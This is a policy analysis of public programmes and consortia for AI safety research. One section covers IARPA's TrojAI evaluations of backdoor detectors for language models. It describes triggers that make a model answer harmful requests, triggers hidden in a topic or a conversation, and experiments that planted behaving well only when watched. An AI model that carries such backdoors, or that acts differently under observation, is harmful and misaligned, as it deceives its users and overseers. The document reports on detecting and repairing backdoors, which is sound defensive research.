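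The perfect scores are unlikely to be luck. If half of the 12 models had backdoors, a random ranking would have a 1 in 924 chance of separating them perfectly. But such a small set can't represent the many ways of tampering with a language model. The evaluators later took the four detectors that had scored 1.00 and tested them on another 12 tampered models, whose triggers worked less reliably. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. In an earlier round with smaller question-answering models, making the triggers less reliable had lowered the typical score by less than 0.05.

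In the second language-model round, in October 2024, no detector did much better than chance, and their average penalties were above 1.0, worse than answering 50% every time. The scores were so poor that the evaluators did not analyse which features had made the models difficult. One possible reason for the failure, judging from the Purdue method, is that a trigger could make a model willing to answer any harmful request, leaving no fixed sentence to find. Reese and colleagues also warn that attackers can use a topic or the course of a conversation as a trigger, which leaves far too many possibilities for a detector to search.

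IARPA also ran two rounds on repair, because throwing away an expensive model is wasteful if someone can remove the backdoor. It scored each repair by

fidelity = (share of successful attacks removed) × (share of normal performance kept).

If a repair cut an attack's success rate from 100% to 20% and lowered accuracy from 90% to 81%, the fidelity would be 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

NIST tested repairs on 21 hidden language models. The best fidelity on the leaderboard was about 0.52, and attacks still worked 66% of the time on average after that repair. Two other methods reduced the models to roughly 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which is what guessing would give, but attacks still worked in 41% and 58% of cases. An entry labelled as the example code NIST had given teams as a template came third out of seven.

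### A hard problem or a failed programme?

IARPA had not promised a finished product, and these results are useful as research because a government office that reads them will know not to trust a backdoor scanner for language models without further evidence. IARPA got them by paying for separate testers and publishing what they found. If the teams had evaluated their own work, the programme could have ended with the perfect scores of April 2024.

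Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer can plant a backdoor that nobody could feasibly find by querying the model. If a buyer can also inspect the model's inner workings, the proof applies only to some simple types of model. Detection may often be possible in practice, but no programme could have produced a scanner that caught every backdoor from the model's answers alone.

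Detection was difficult partly because detectors often raised false alarms over clean models with faults that nobody had planted. A clean model can learn a bad shortcut, such as associating cows with grass, and then respond to a field much as a tampered model responds to its trigger. A buyer worried only about sabotage would count these alarms as errors, but a hospital or an army would want to know about the fault whatever its cause. TrojAI's methods are therefore somewhat more relevant to AI safety in general than its original purpose suggests.

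The evaluators also tested whether an AI system might learn to behave well only while someone was watching, which is closer to what many safety researchers worry about. They rewarded agents in simple simulated worlds for doing this. None learned it through ordinary training, though the evaluators could easily plant the behaviour by tampering with the training. A few small experiments can't show whether much more capable systems would learn it by themselves.

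IARPA can fairly be criticised for its timing. In February 2023 Meta released the LLaMA models, which made the work on language models practical, but the first TrojAI round on them came in April 2024. The programme ended soon after the failures of that autumn. Reese and colleagues write that TrojAI felt as if it was ending too soon. They list reasoning models, AI agents and language models above about seven billion parameters among the subjects it left for others.

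### What a shared test is worth

TrojAI's test models may be its most reusable product. NIST has published many of them with records of how it made them, including the *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* data for the round in which the detectors failed. A small laboratory would struggle to make such a collection itself. Training one of the simpler image classifiers took five to ten hours on a powerful graphics processor, so the 1,392 models in the August 2020 round would take a single processor about ten to nineteen months.

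A public leaderboard also makes it harder to publish a method that works only on its inventors' own examples, and it lets evaluators compare and combine approaches. When the test team combined the best software from each group, the result beat the best single entry in ten of the first eleven rounds. That supports the ARPA practice of funding competing groups, although the advantage was less consistent on models that the testers had held back.

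The drawback is that teams tune their detectors to the test models. In the early picture rounds, a detector that did well in one round often did badly on models from another, although software from a group that included Purdue improved in this respect. Collections also go out of date, so the sponsor has to keep paying for new models to keep the scores meaningful. Outside researchers took part less than IARPA had hoped, and reaching people the agency did not fund is one of the main reasons to hold a public contest.

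GARD and TrojAI both lasted long enough to help train researchers, since a programme of about four years can support most of a doctorate. Researchers at seven universities worked on TrojAI's funded teams. Counting how many of their students still work on AI security would take little effort.

### SABER and the standing red team

After GARD, DARPA changed direction. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), presented to possible applicants in March 2025, describes a programme that funds no work on defences. SABER aims to build a red team that can test the AI in military vehicles and drones likely to enter service within one to three years.

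Researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks in simulations or under careful control. A patch that fools a camera in a laboratory might fail in rain and dust, or when the vehicle also has other sensors. But an enemy might combine several weaknesses that researchers had studied separately. DARPA concludes on its *SABER* page that the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". Without knowing which attacks work in the field, the armed forces could spend heavily on defending against the wrong one.

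DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes a programme in which several contractors develop ways to attack AI and one contractor combines them into a common toolkit. A government team then uses the toolkit against vehicles and drones operated by a separate team, in exercises lasting at least a week. The organisers vary how much the attackers know about the target, from everything to nothing. They measure how much computing power the attackers use and how badly the attacks disrupt the machine and the decisions of the person supervising it. The first exercise, planned for a month after the programme's start, was mainly meant to establish a baseline.

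SABER's separation of attackers from operators is a strength and resembles the final tests of HACMS. The programme also corrects GARD's main weakness by letting contractors invent attacks for the system they are testing. The contractors will tell the operators what they find, but the repairs will need separate funding.

DARPA planned to start in early November 2025, almost eight months after Bastian's presentation. *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, February 2026) reported that one contractor, BAE Systems, had won a $3.9 million award. DARPA's page on the programme gives no results from the exercises, and outsiders may never see many, because participants need a security clearance and DARPA must approve any publication. The secrecy is understandable, since a detailed account of what disables an American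 drone would help an enemy. The programme also covers attacks on enemy drones.

Secrecy makes SABER hard to judge by its technical results and limits its value to civilian researchers. It also makes SABER a poor way to bring newcomers into the field, especially as many graduate students in American computer science are foreign citizens. Military users seem more likely to adopt its work. DARPA named likely recipients before choosing its teams, including the Pentagon's testing office, US Cyber Command and an Army office that plays the enemy in tests. These organisations already have a use for a red team, whereas a new defence can be adopted only if a system's developers are willing to change it.

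SABER excludes generative AI, which IARPA covers in BENGAL (Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations), a programme introduced in 2023. BENGAL studies language model failures that could mislead an intelligence analyst, such as biased summaries, invented facts, leaks of sensitive information and answers based on unreliable sources. These failures also affect civilian users and, unlike backdoors, can occur without anyone tampering with the model. They are harder to score than TrojAI's backdoors, because TrojAI's testers knew which models had been tampered with. Two experts may disagree about whether a summary is biased, and an unsupported inference that is harmless in one report could be a serious error in another. IARPA could still publish scores from outside testers, as it did for TrojAI.

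## What has been measured about DARPA and agencies modelled on it

People who want more agencies like DARPA usually point to its inventions. Azoulay and colleagues note that the agency's fiftieth-anniversary history featured stealth aircraft, GPS and the internet. Historians have also credited it with a role in the personal computer, the laser and Microsoft Windows. Supporters of ARPA-E argue similarly. AAU (2026), an association of leading American research universities, lists companies the agency has funded, including Fervo Energy, a geothermal power developer.

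DARPA has clearly backed some very important work. But the list of its successes is poor evidence of what a new programme would achieve, because people compiled it after they knew which projects had succeeded and left out the ones that failed.

### Credit, luck and averages

Credit for the famous inventions is also hard to divide. DARPA funded Transit, an earlier satellite navigation system, and later helped shrink GPS receivers, but the Air Force led the development of GPS. DARPA started the computer network that became the internet, NSF then extended it, and companies brought it to the public.

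An evaluator would ideally know what would have happened without DARPA. *Transitioning DARPA Technology* (Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, 2001) asks whether the internet would have come a little later anyway, and whether the alternative would have been better or worse, but does not try to answer.

Azoulay and colleagues add that the returns to research are extremely uneven, so one success can justify many failures. If 149 of an agency's 150 programmes return $1 million each and the other returns $1 billion, the average return is about $7.7 million, which is far from what any single programme returned.

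Breakthroughs are also so rare that Congress could watch an agency for years without learning whether it is good or mediocre. If each programme has a 1% chance of a breakthrough, an agency that completes 150 programmes has a 22% chance of producing none. If the chance per programme is 0.5%, that rises to 47%.

### Counting every programme

A fairer test would follow all of an agency's programmes and count how many led to something that people used. GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) attempted this for the 150 programmes that DARPA had successfully completed in fiscal years 2010 to 2014. DARPA had defined and recorded transitions into use so inconsistently that GAO could not calculate a reliable rate. Even a reliable rate would have left out any programmes that DARPA stopped early.

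The auditors drew a random sample of ten programmes and identified four factors that had helped their results reach users. Two were generally visible from the start, namely military or commercial demand for the technology and a link to a subject in which DARPA had a lasting interest. The other two appeared later, when teams worked closely with likely users and met clear technical goals. Random sampling avoids selecting only successful programmes, but ten are too few to show how much each factor matters.

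The case for public money is strongest for AI safety research that no buyer has asked for, but GAO's analysis suggests that the results of such programmes will have the most trouble finding a user.

GAO also found that DARPA left transition largely to its programme managers and gave them little training in it. It recommended that DARPA check transition plans at its milestone reviews, train managers better and release more technical data from finished programmes. The Pentagon replied that DARPA's director already discussed transition at those reviews and that tailored training suited managers on short terms. It also refused to require wider use of the public data catalogues. GAO closed all three recommendations as not implemented, though DARPA moved its transition staff into the director's office.

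Other Pentagon programmes do report transition rates, and the rates look high. GAO's *DOD Rapid Innovation Program* (2015) checked 44 finished projects from a scheme that mostly funded small businesses and found that half had reached military users. GAO's *Defense Technology Development* (2013) collected figures from 20 programmes that help move technology into military use. These programmes reported an average transition rate of over 70%.

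Neither figure is a fair benchmark for DARPA, which is supposed to start with ideas that may not work. Most of the 20 programmes chose fairly mature technology, and the Rapid Innovation Program funded only about 4% of the ideas companies submitted. The 70% figure also came from the programmes' own records. About a quarter of the projects had gone to organisations such as test centres for further development, and most programmes did not check what happened after the handover. The Rapid Innovation Program was not especially fast, taking about 18 months to choose projects and award contracts.

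### The programmes that DARPA began in 1991

The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies came closer to a fair count fourteen years before GAO's review of DARPA. DARPA paid for the study and a DARPA official contributed ideas, so the work was not fully independent. Its results also describe the DARPA of the 1990s.

The researchers first compiled a conventional list and found at least 124 unclassified products that had passed from DARPA to the armed forces in about 40 years, or roughly three a year. They rated six as "disruptive", meaning they had dramatically changed how the armed forces operated. The six included stealth and the internet but not GPS.

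They then chose fiscal year 1991, which was long enough ago for results to have appeared and recent enough for people to remember the work. They used old budgets, directors' statements and calls for proposals to identify the programmes DARPA started that year, leaving out one on illegal drugs that they considered untypical. They followed the remaining 18 until each had succeeded, failed or turned out to be still in development. Twelve had transitioned, a rate of 67%, compared with the 25% or so they had expected.

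| What the evaluators followed | State of the technology at the start | Share that transitioned |
|---|---|---|
| 150 DARPA programmes completed in 2010–14 | Mostly early | No reliable figure |
| All 18 DARPA programmes from 1991 | Mixed | 67% |
| The nine of those 18 that were neither insertion programmes nor consortia | Mostly early | 56% |
| 44 Rapid Innovation Program projects | Mostly mature | 50% |
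| 20 Pentagon transition programmes | Mostly mature | Over 70%, by their own count |

Half of the 1991 programmes were set up in ways that favoured transition. Five were "insertion" programmes, meant to put a technology into military equipment, and four were consortia in which companies shared the costs. Seven of these nine transitioned, compared with five of the other nine. The study also counted a product as a success if the armed forces had adopted it in a major system still under development, even if that system had not yet entered service.

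With only 18 programmes, the long-run transition rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 87%. The researchers rated none of the 12 successes as disruptive and put eight in their lowest category, which meant little more than that the product had transitioned. They suspected that DARPA had taken fewer risks that year than in the rest of the decade. Five of the six programmes that had not transitioned were early-stage research, as is most AI safety work.

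Even so, this is much better evidence than the list of famous inventions. The researchers' earlier list of transitions from the 1990s had included only half of the successes they found by following the 1991 programmes. Companies often don't mention DARPA's part in their products, and programme managers leave before the results arrive. Lists of inventions therefore exaggerate how often DARPA has a major impact and miss many of its smaller successes.

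Two of the 1991 programmes show what a yes-or-no count of successes leaves out. In one, DARPA cut the price of a synthetic diamond material for cooling electronics from $1,000 a carat to less than $1. The programme still counted as a failure, because the armed forces decided that redesigning their equipment to use the material wasn't worth the money. In the other, Honeywell developed a tiny laser for sending data through optical cables, and by 2001 the technology had a market worth $10 billion a year. The programme manager said that the technology had been on the verge of a breakthrough and that DARPA had pushed it through. That push may have been decisive, but someone else might soon have finished a technology so close to success.

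The researchers recommended a better system for recording transitions. Judging from what GAO found in 2015, DARPA had not built one that worked.

### ARPA-E's start-ups

ARPA-E has given researchers better material because it has let them use internal data and they can count what its companies do. Early figures had no comparison group. The National Academies' *ARPA-E Making Progress Toward Achieving Mission, Says New Assessment* (2017) reported that a quarter of project teams or technologies had won further funding, about half had led to published research and 13% had obtained patents.

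*Fact of the Week* (2018), a bulletin from the Washington think tank ITIF, publicised a comparison in which ARPA-E projects were five times as likely as other Department of Energy projects to produce both a patent and a scientific paper. The difference is real, but the test favours ARPA-E. As Azoulay and colleagues explain, the department's other offices divide sharply into those that do basic science and those that develop technology, so fewer of their projects would be expected to produce both.

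A more careful study, *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020), followed the 25 start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010. It compared them with firms that ARPA-E had rejected but publicly encouraged, firms funded by another Department of Energy office, and other young clean-energy companies. The full sample had 1,287 firms.

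After their awards, 80% of the ARPA-E start-ups filed for at least one patent, a higher share than in any other group. But they were also stronger beforehand, as 56% already had venture capital, compared with 18% of the rejected firms, and 56% had filed for a patent, compared with 38%. The researchers therefore used a statistical model that adjusted for each firm's age, technology, earlier patents and earlier investment. In this model, an ARPA-E award was associated with about twice as many expected patents (a coefficient of 0.71 on the log scale). When the researchers compared only closely matched firms, the plausible range was 1.5 to 3.2 times as many.

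ARPA-E may have caused the extra patents through its money and active management, or by urging firms to file, since it likes to publicise its patents. Its managers may also be good at spotting firms that are already inventive. The researchers could not rule this out, because managers rely heavily on their own judgement and no database records what they noticed.

The commercial results were weaker. ARPA-E's start-ups were not significantly more likely than similar companies to survive, be bought or sell shares to the public. About 52% raised venture capital after the award, against 40% of the other clean-energy firms, but after adjusting for the firms' earlier records, the difference could easily be due to chance. The closely matched comparison included only 25 ARPA-E start-ups. Its results were consistent with those start-ups raising anywhere from 30% less money than similar firms to five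 times as much, so the study could have missed a large commercial advantage.

ARPA-E's start-ups did better than the rejected applicants, but this seems to be because the rejected firms did badly. They raised only about a quarter as much venture capital as ordinary clean-energy start-ups, after the same adjustments. Comparing winners with losers could make almost any competition look valuable if the judges can recognise a weak company.

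The National Academies published the newest evaluation of ARPA-E in August 2026. The announcement, *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (Lowry, 2026), reports that patents and later funding rose for companies that won awards, compared with those that applied and lost. According to *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns* (Hiar, 2026), ARPA-E had spent $4.2 billion on more than 1,700 projects, and at least 173 companies had grown out of them and raised $15.2 billion from private investors. Investors might have backed some of those companies anyway, so the $15.2 billion isn't a return on the public money. Grist reports an estimate that about 40% of ARPA-E's grants had a "crowding in" effect, in which other companies copied a technology once a start-up had shown that it worked.

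Congress requested the evaluation and ARPA-E funded it. The National Academies disclosed that one committee member advised an investor in ARPA-E companies and another supervised staff with ARPA-E funding. The funding and these ties are a reason to put more weight on results that outsiders can check. They don't make the committee wrong, though, and people who know the field well often have such ties.

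The ARPA model may also not be necessary for this kind of success. Cohen (2026) reports that small companies that won awards from NSF's seed fund, which does not follow the ARPA model, were more likely than a control group to patent, attract private money, be bought or go public. Results elsewhere vary, though. Goldstein and colleagues found that firms in the Department of Energy's small-business scheme produced patents at about half the rate of other clean-energy start-ups.

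Patents and venture capital would be poor measures of success in AI safety, because researchers often give their tools away and the benefits may go to people who never pay for them. But a new programme could copy the better parts of the ARPA-E study by keeping a list of applicants who narrowly missed funding, following their work from the start, and tracking similar researchers who never applied.

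### Where the model fits

Azoulay and three colleagues propose three conditions for using the ARPA model. They give reasons for the conditions but don't compare programmes that met them with programmes that didn't. All four researchers had taken part in the first National Academies review of ARPA-E.

One condition is a mission that a manager can break into measurable goals. The second is a technology that already exists but that few people have explored. Such a technology is at the bottom of an S-curve, where progress is often slow at first, speeds up as people work on the technology and slows again as it nears its limits. The ARPA model doesn't suit pure science or the polishing of an established product.

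The last condition is an obstacle that stops private companies from taking a good idea to market. A new energy technology may need a huge factory before it earns anything, and must then compete with cheap existing power. Defence firms may be unable to sell a secret product to other buyers. The model is less necessary in drug development, because start-ups can sell promising medicines to larger companies that know how to complete their development.

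AI safety covers problems that meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| Problem | Can a sponsor set a measurable goal? | Is it a young technology? | Would companies neglect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and repairing software flaws with AI | Yes | Yes | Partly, though many would buy it |
| Detecting backdoors | Yes, if testers plant them | Yes, for language models | Largely |
| Resisting adversarial inputs | Only for known attacks | Less so, after a decade of work | Partly |
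| Explaining how large models work | With difficulty | Yes | Partly |
| Failures among many AI agents | Not yet | There is little to build on | Largely |

The easiest goals to measure are often ones that companies already have some reason to pursue. Backdoor detection fits all three conditions best, and IARPA's TrojAI programme largely followed the DARPA model, but its detectors still failed on the harder language models. A good fit with the DARPA model therefore doesn't guarantee that a problem can be solved.

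AI also complicates the idea of an S-shaped curve, because a new kind of model can make a safety method obsolete. Researchers who were far up one curve could then be near the bottom of another.

Azoulay and colleagues think a clear mission matters more to DARPA than having one big customer, the armed forces. Some scholars think DARPA depends on that customer, but Azoulay and colleagues point out that the military now buys only a small share of the computers and chips it relies on, and that DARPA has to influence industries that mostly serve other people. Similarly, if DARPA wants a safety method to appear in commercial AI models, it has to persuade companies whose main customers are elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues also regard ARPA agencies as a complement to other research funding, so moving money out of ordinary grants to pay for one would go against their advice.

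### The objection from two former managers

In *No, We Don't Need Another ARPA*, Paschkewitz and Patt (2023), both former DARPA programme managers who admire the agency's work, argue that the rush to create new ARPAs overlooks the greatest competitive strength of the United States, its ability to spread inventions. They describe three obstacles to that spread: academic findings often stay within narrow specialities, venture capitalists want large returns within five to ten years, and most of the big corporate laboratories that once turned research into products have gone. They argue that another agency producing prototypes would not remove any of these obstacles.

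Paschkewitz and Patt would rather copy the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a federal agency that helped the American aircraft industry in the 1920s and 1930s. It ran wind tunnels, tested wing shapes and published the results as tables and drawings that engineers could use directly. It did not fund the aircraft companies. They also recommend collaborations like the American chip-makers' consortium SEMATECH, year-long exchanges of researchers between universities and companies, and government promises to buy new products in advance.

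Start-ups funded by ARPA-E patented much more than their rivals but had no clear commercial advantage. Natron Energy, which received ARPA-E money for a new type of battery, announced a $1.4 billion factory in 2024, failed to find investors for it and closed the following year.

The comparison with AI is weaker, because a company can add a better safety method to its next model without building a factory. In several parts of the field there is also nothing ready to spread. For example, nobody has made a reliable backdoor scanner for language models. The objection is stronger for methods that already work, such as the testing tools from DARPA's earlier programmes, whose main problems are finding users and paying for upkeep. A permanent public laboratory that maintained those tools and published comparable tests of new models would be a reasonable equivalent of the wind tunnels.

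In *A Focus on Diffusion Capacity*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the head of Speculative Technologies, a private organisation inspired by DARPA, replies that an ARPA can also spread technology. DARPA backed SEMATECH, and ARPA-E employs advisers who help its teams reach the market. He concedes that the government agencies have become more rule-bound and tend to favour established universities and contractors, which may be a reason to set up private ones like his. The chief technology officer of MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, also wants a new ARPA, arguing that AI is one of two fields with no suitable agency because NIST lacks an ARPA's budget and its system for funding outside researchers.

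### Making failures informative

Adam Russell, an anthropologist who managed programmes at IARPA and DARPA, led ARPA-H temporarily when the government created it in 2022. He was surprised by how little anyone knew about what made an ARPA work. In Issues in Science and Technology (2023), he writes that the standard advice is hard to follow because it conflicts. Agencies are supposed to end many projects early without ending a good one by mistake, and to stay focused while always looking for new opportunities.

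Russell would treat each piece of advice as a prediction and test it. Before a programme started, managers would record how likely they thought it was to succeed. The agency would track how many programmes failed, and staff would study afterwards what had gone wrong. He distinguishes a technical failure, in which a project worth trying doesn't work, from a mistake. An agency with hardly any technical failures may be making the mistake of choosing safe projects.

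Suppose a manager gives each of ten programmes a 20% chance of success. About two should succeed. If the estimates were right and the programmes independent, six or more would succeed less than 1% of the time. Six successes would therefore suggest that the projects were safer than the agency had claimed, or that its managers judged risk badly. A list of the successes alone would not reveal either problem.

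Russell puts the unofficial target success rate for an ARPA's programmes at between 5% and 30%. That is far below the 67% transition rate for DARPA's 1991 programmes, though people who quote the lower range probably mean a bigger success than a transition. Without an agreed definition of success, a 67% rate could mean that DARPA chose well or that it was too cautious.

Agencies have reason to resist publishing their failure rates, because doing so invites criticism from Congress. An ARPA also has few career officials to defend it, since most of its managers soon leave. Lowry reports that ARPA-E was nevertheless asked in the 2026 evaluation to publicise lessons from projects that missed their milestones and to reward managers for taking risks.

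An AI safety programme would be a good place to start, because its failures can be useful in themselves, as TrojAI's were. Forecasts recorded before each TrojAI round would also have shown whether IARPA knew how hard it would be to detect trojans in the language models.

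## How research consortia are built, from SEMATECH to the NIST AI Consortium

DARPA usually pays rival teams to compete, but rivals in a consortium agree to cooperate, normally on pre-competitive research, meaning work whose results they are willing to share. Kraprayoon wanted a new consortium for AI assurance and security, and Paschkewitz and Patt recommended collaborations like SEMATECH, which American chip-makers founded in 1987. NIST already runs an AI consortium of more than 280 members, though it works very differently from SEMATECH.

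### What the members have to agree

The founders first decide who may join. Fourteen companies can keep a secret better than 280 organisations, but a large group brings in people whom the industry would otherwise ignore. The founders then decide who pays, and whether members may contribute staff, computing or data instead of cash. A board of members, the largest contributors or a government official might choose the projects. The members also need rules on who owns an invention and who may use it without paying. Finally, they decide whether to publish results at once, after a delay or not at all.

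Rival companies that plan research together also run a legal risk, because competition law restricts agreements between them. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 reduced that risk by requiring courts to weigh a research venture's benefits against any harm to competition. Under the Act, a venture that has notified the government pays only actual damages if it loses a case, instead of triple damages.

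### The free-rider problem

Suppose a consortium of ten AI companies could share a set of tests for AI agents. Every $1 million of research produces results worth $300,000 to each company, or $3 million to all ten. The consortium publishes all the results, and each company decides whether to contribute $1 million.

| One company's choice | The other nine pay | Nobody else pays |
|---|---|---|
| Pays $1 million | Gains $2.0 million | Loses $0.7 million |
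| Pays nothing | Gains $2.7 million | Gains nothing |

Each of the ten companies is $0.7 million better off paying nothing, whatever the others do, so nobody pays and each misses a gain of $2 million.

Membership fees change the choice if the consortium shares its results only with those who pay. With *k* paying members, each gains (0.3*k* − 1) million dollars, which is positive once there are four. Joining therefore makes sense only for a company that expects at least three others to join. The consortium could fail to start even though everyone would like it to exist.

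A government can help a consortium start by matching its members' fees. A dollar-for-dollar match doubles the research each payment buys, so two members are enough. Matching helps much less when the results are free to everyone. With the same match, a company would get back $0.6 million for each $1 million it paid, and the government would have to add more than $2.33 to each private dollar before paying made sense.

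Members could also share the results with everyone after a delay. Suppose the delay leaves outsiders with a fraction *f* of the value. When the other nine companies are paying, the tenth gains $2.0 million by joining and $2.7 million × *f* by staying out. It should therefore join if *f* is below about 0.74, meaning that the delay removes a little over a quarter of the value. This seems a sensible compromise for much AI safety research, which does most good when everybody uses it, although a year's delay is a serious drawback when models change so quickly.

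None of these rules helps when the benefit goes mainly to people outside the consortium. If each $1 million of research were worth only $50,000 to each of the ten companies, together they would get back half of what they spent, so they would refuse to pay even if they trusted one another completely. Kraprayoon's neglected problems, such as failures among many interacting AI agents, may be like this. If so, public money has to cover most of the cost.

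The example also treats a contribution as a sum of money that anyone can check, but a company can pay its fee on time and still send its second-best engineers and withhold its best ideas.

### SEMATECH changes its mind

By the mid-1980s Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in world chip sales. The fourteen founders of SEMATECH, among them IBM, Intel, AT&T and Texas Instruments, wanted to catch up in manufacturing. They opened a plant in Austin, Texas, and hired Robert Noyce, a co-founder of Intel, to run the consortium. Each member paid 1% of its annual semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Congress roughly matched this with about $100 million a year through DARPA. Federal funding had passed $800 million by the time it ended in 1996.

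SEMATECH thus combined member fees with matching funds, as in the example, and members got the first use of its results. Members also lent it engineers for a few months to more than two years. These engineers made up about half of the technical staff and took what they learned back to their employers. Only American-owned companies could join, and SEMATECH turned away Hitachi's American subsidiary. T. J. Rodgers, who ran the smaller chip-maker Cypress, complained that the minimum fee shut out companies like his even though their taxes supported their larger rivals.

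SEMATECH's members had first planned to develop manufacturing processes together. But a company's process was one of its most valuable secrets, and few wanted to share their best work with competitors. Within a few years SEMATECH was instead spending much of its money on paying the suppliers of chip-making machines to improve their equipment, and it tested the results. All the members bought such machines, so they could all benefit from better ones without revealing much to each other.

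Some members disliked the new agenda. Micron and LSI Logic left in 1992, and Harris soon followed. Not every supplier recovered, either. SEMATECH gave a great deal of help to GCA, which made the machines that print circuit patterns on chips, but chip-makers had already turned to its competitors and GCA closed in 1993. Congress also changed the agenda by setting aside about $10 million of the 1993 money for cleaner manufacturing, after a campaign by community and labour groups. This shows that a sponsor can reserve part of a consortium's budget for a problem the members would have left alone.

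AI companies would probably face a similar choice. A method that makes a chatbot more reliable may also help to sell the chatbot, so its inventor has reason to keep the method private. Companies can cooperate more easily on shared tests and secure hardware. Redirecting a consortium towards these might help it survive, but a sponsor that founded it to develop better safety methods would no longer get the research it wanted.

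### Did SEMATECH increase research?

In 1993 SEMATECH reached its target of making chips with 0.35-micron features using only American equipment, and at about the same time American companies regained the lead in world chip sales. Its supporters linked the two, but the recovery alone is weak evidence of SEMATECH's effect. American firms were also profiting from the boom in personal computers, South Korean companies were taking memory-chip sales from Japanese ones, and a 1986 trade agreement had opened the Japanese market a little.

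In 1996 the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow asked whether SEMATECH's members spent more on research because they belonged to it. They compared members' research spending, as a share of sales, with that of other American chip companies before and after 1987. Membership appeared to lower the share by about 1.4 percentage points, which amounted to a cut of about 9% in the members' own research spending, or some $300 million a year.

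The members cut their research spending by about $300 million a year, about three times the federal contribution of $100 million. If they counted their membership fees as research spending, as companies normally would, total spending fell by about $200 million a year even with the federal money included.

Irwin and Klenow describe two things a consortium might do. It might commit its members to spending more on research that also benefits others, which would justify a subsidy. Or it might let them share work they had been duplicating, and so do as much research for less money. The result fits the second account better. If that account is right, the members had good reason to pay for SEMATECH themselves, and the subsidy probably did not produce additional research.

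In the example above, matching funds matter most at the beginning, when each company is waiting to see who else will join. SEMATECH's later history gives this some support. In 1994 its members decided to give up federal money after 1996, and the consortium continued without it and later admitted foreign companies. That doesn't prove that it could have started without the money.

The estimate is also open to question because companies chose whether to join, and members may have differed from other firms in ways the comparison missed. If a company's sales grow fast enough, its research spending can rise every year and still fall as a share of sales. Irwin and Klenow did not measure the benefits to equipment suppliers or their other customers, which became more important after SEMATECH changed its agenda.

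Another 1996 study, by Albert Link, David Teece and William Finan, was more favourable. They estimated a return of about 63% a year on eleven SEMATECH projects, based on the benefits members reported. Both findings can be true, because members who save money by sharing research will report a high return whether or not anyone does more research as a result.

If ten AI companies are each building the same test for dangerous chemical knowledge, a consortium that lets them build it once is useful, and a fall in their combined safety spending is good news. If they are spending too little on safety to begin with, the same fall could leave the public worse off. Nobody can tell which has happened unless the sponsor records each member's safety spending before the consortium starts, because companies don't currently publish good enough figures.

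### Defence consortia and the firms that run them

Most of the Pentagon's consortia exist to make purchasing easier, and their members often do no research together. The Pentagon signs one large agreement, known as an "other transaction" agreement, with the consortium, normally through a managing firm such as Advanced Technology International (ATI), a nonprofit in South Carolina. When an office wants a prototype, the managing firm sends the request to the members. They reply with short papers or full proposals, and government experts pick the winners. The managing firm then signs an agreement with each winner, passes on the payments and collects the reports. Some consortia keep good proposals that just missed out, so an office with spare money can fund one later without a new competition.

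Members usually pay a small annual fee, often a few hundred dollars. The managing firm earns most of its income from the government, commonly as a fee of a few per cent of the money it handles. On a $50 million AI safety programme, a 4% fee would be $2 million, as much as the largest award in CLARA, DARPA's programme on combining machine learning with explicit rules. That could still be worth paying for an agency that lacks the staff to negotiate dozens of agreements, and the firm spares small laboratories from dealing with the Pentagon directly. But because the firm earns a share of the money, it benefits when more funding goes through consortia, whether or not they are the best method.

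In 2021 the Pentagon's inspector general audited 13 of these agreements, together worth up to $24.6 billion, and found that the department did not properly track what it awarded through consortia. Federal spending records tended to list the managing firm as the recipient, so outsiders could not easily see who was doing the work. GAO reviewed the consortia the following year and recommended better planning for such awards. By then, Congress had told the Pentagon to publish a list of the consortia it uses.

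In 2020 the government bought Covid-19 vaccines from Pfizer and Novavax through a consortium that ATI managed, in deals worth about $1.95 billion and $1.6 billion. National Public Radio reported that September that at least $6 billion of pandemic contracts had gone through ATI. When a campaign group asked the health department for the Novavax contract, the department replied that it had no such record because the company's agreement was with ATI.

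Members of a consortium can compete in earnest for awards, but the competition is limited to them. A laboratory that hasn't joined may not see a request in time to answer it, and since most of the awards are other transactions, GAO is unlikely to hear a losing bidder's protest. An agency could avoid much of this by posting every request publicly and letting newcomers join on the day they apply. It could also publish each winner's name, award amount and milestones. Kraprayoon's consortium would have used other transactions and might well have needed a managing firm, so it would have been worth settling these terms at the start.

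### The NIST AI Consortium

NIST's consortium gives its members no money. Each member signs a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), under which a federal laboratory and an outside party share work. The laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and facilities but cannot pay the other party. NIST expects members to bring technical expertise, models, data or products, infrastructure for projects, and space for workshops.

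NIST announced its plan for the consortium on 2 November 2023 in *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), a notice saying it would select suitable organisations on a first-come, first-served basis. More than 600 had sent letters of interest by mid-January, according to NIST. The consortium began with more than 200 members on 8 February 2024, 98 days after the notice. That is very quick for a project of that size, and was possible partly because NIST had no awards to negotiate.

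NIST's list of first members includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with research groups such as Redwood Research and METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It also includes large banks, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO trade union federation, the New York Public Library, a seed company, and state agencies from California and Kansas. The consortium had more than 290 members by December 2024. NIST now puts the number at more than 280 and hasn't explained the difference.

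| | SEMATECH, 1987–96 | Typical defence consortium | NIST AI Consortium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join | American-owned chip-makers | Organisations that qualify and pay a small fee | Organisations with relevant expertise that pass NIST's checks, including foreign ones |
| Who pays | Members and Congress, about equally | The Pentagon pays the winners and the managing firm | Members cover their own work and NIST supplies staff |
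| Who sets the agenda | Mainly the members | The Pentagon | NIST, following government priorities |
| Who owns results | Members have free use | Usually the winner, on negotiated terms | Depends on the CRADA |
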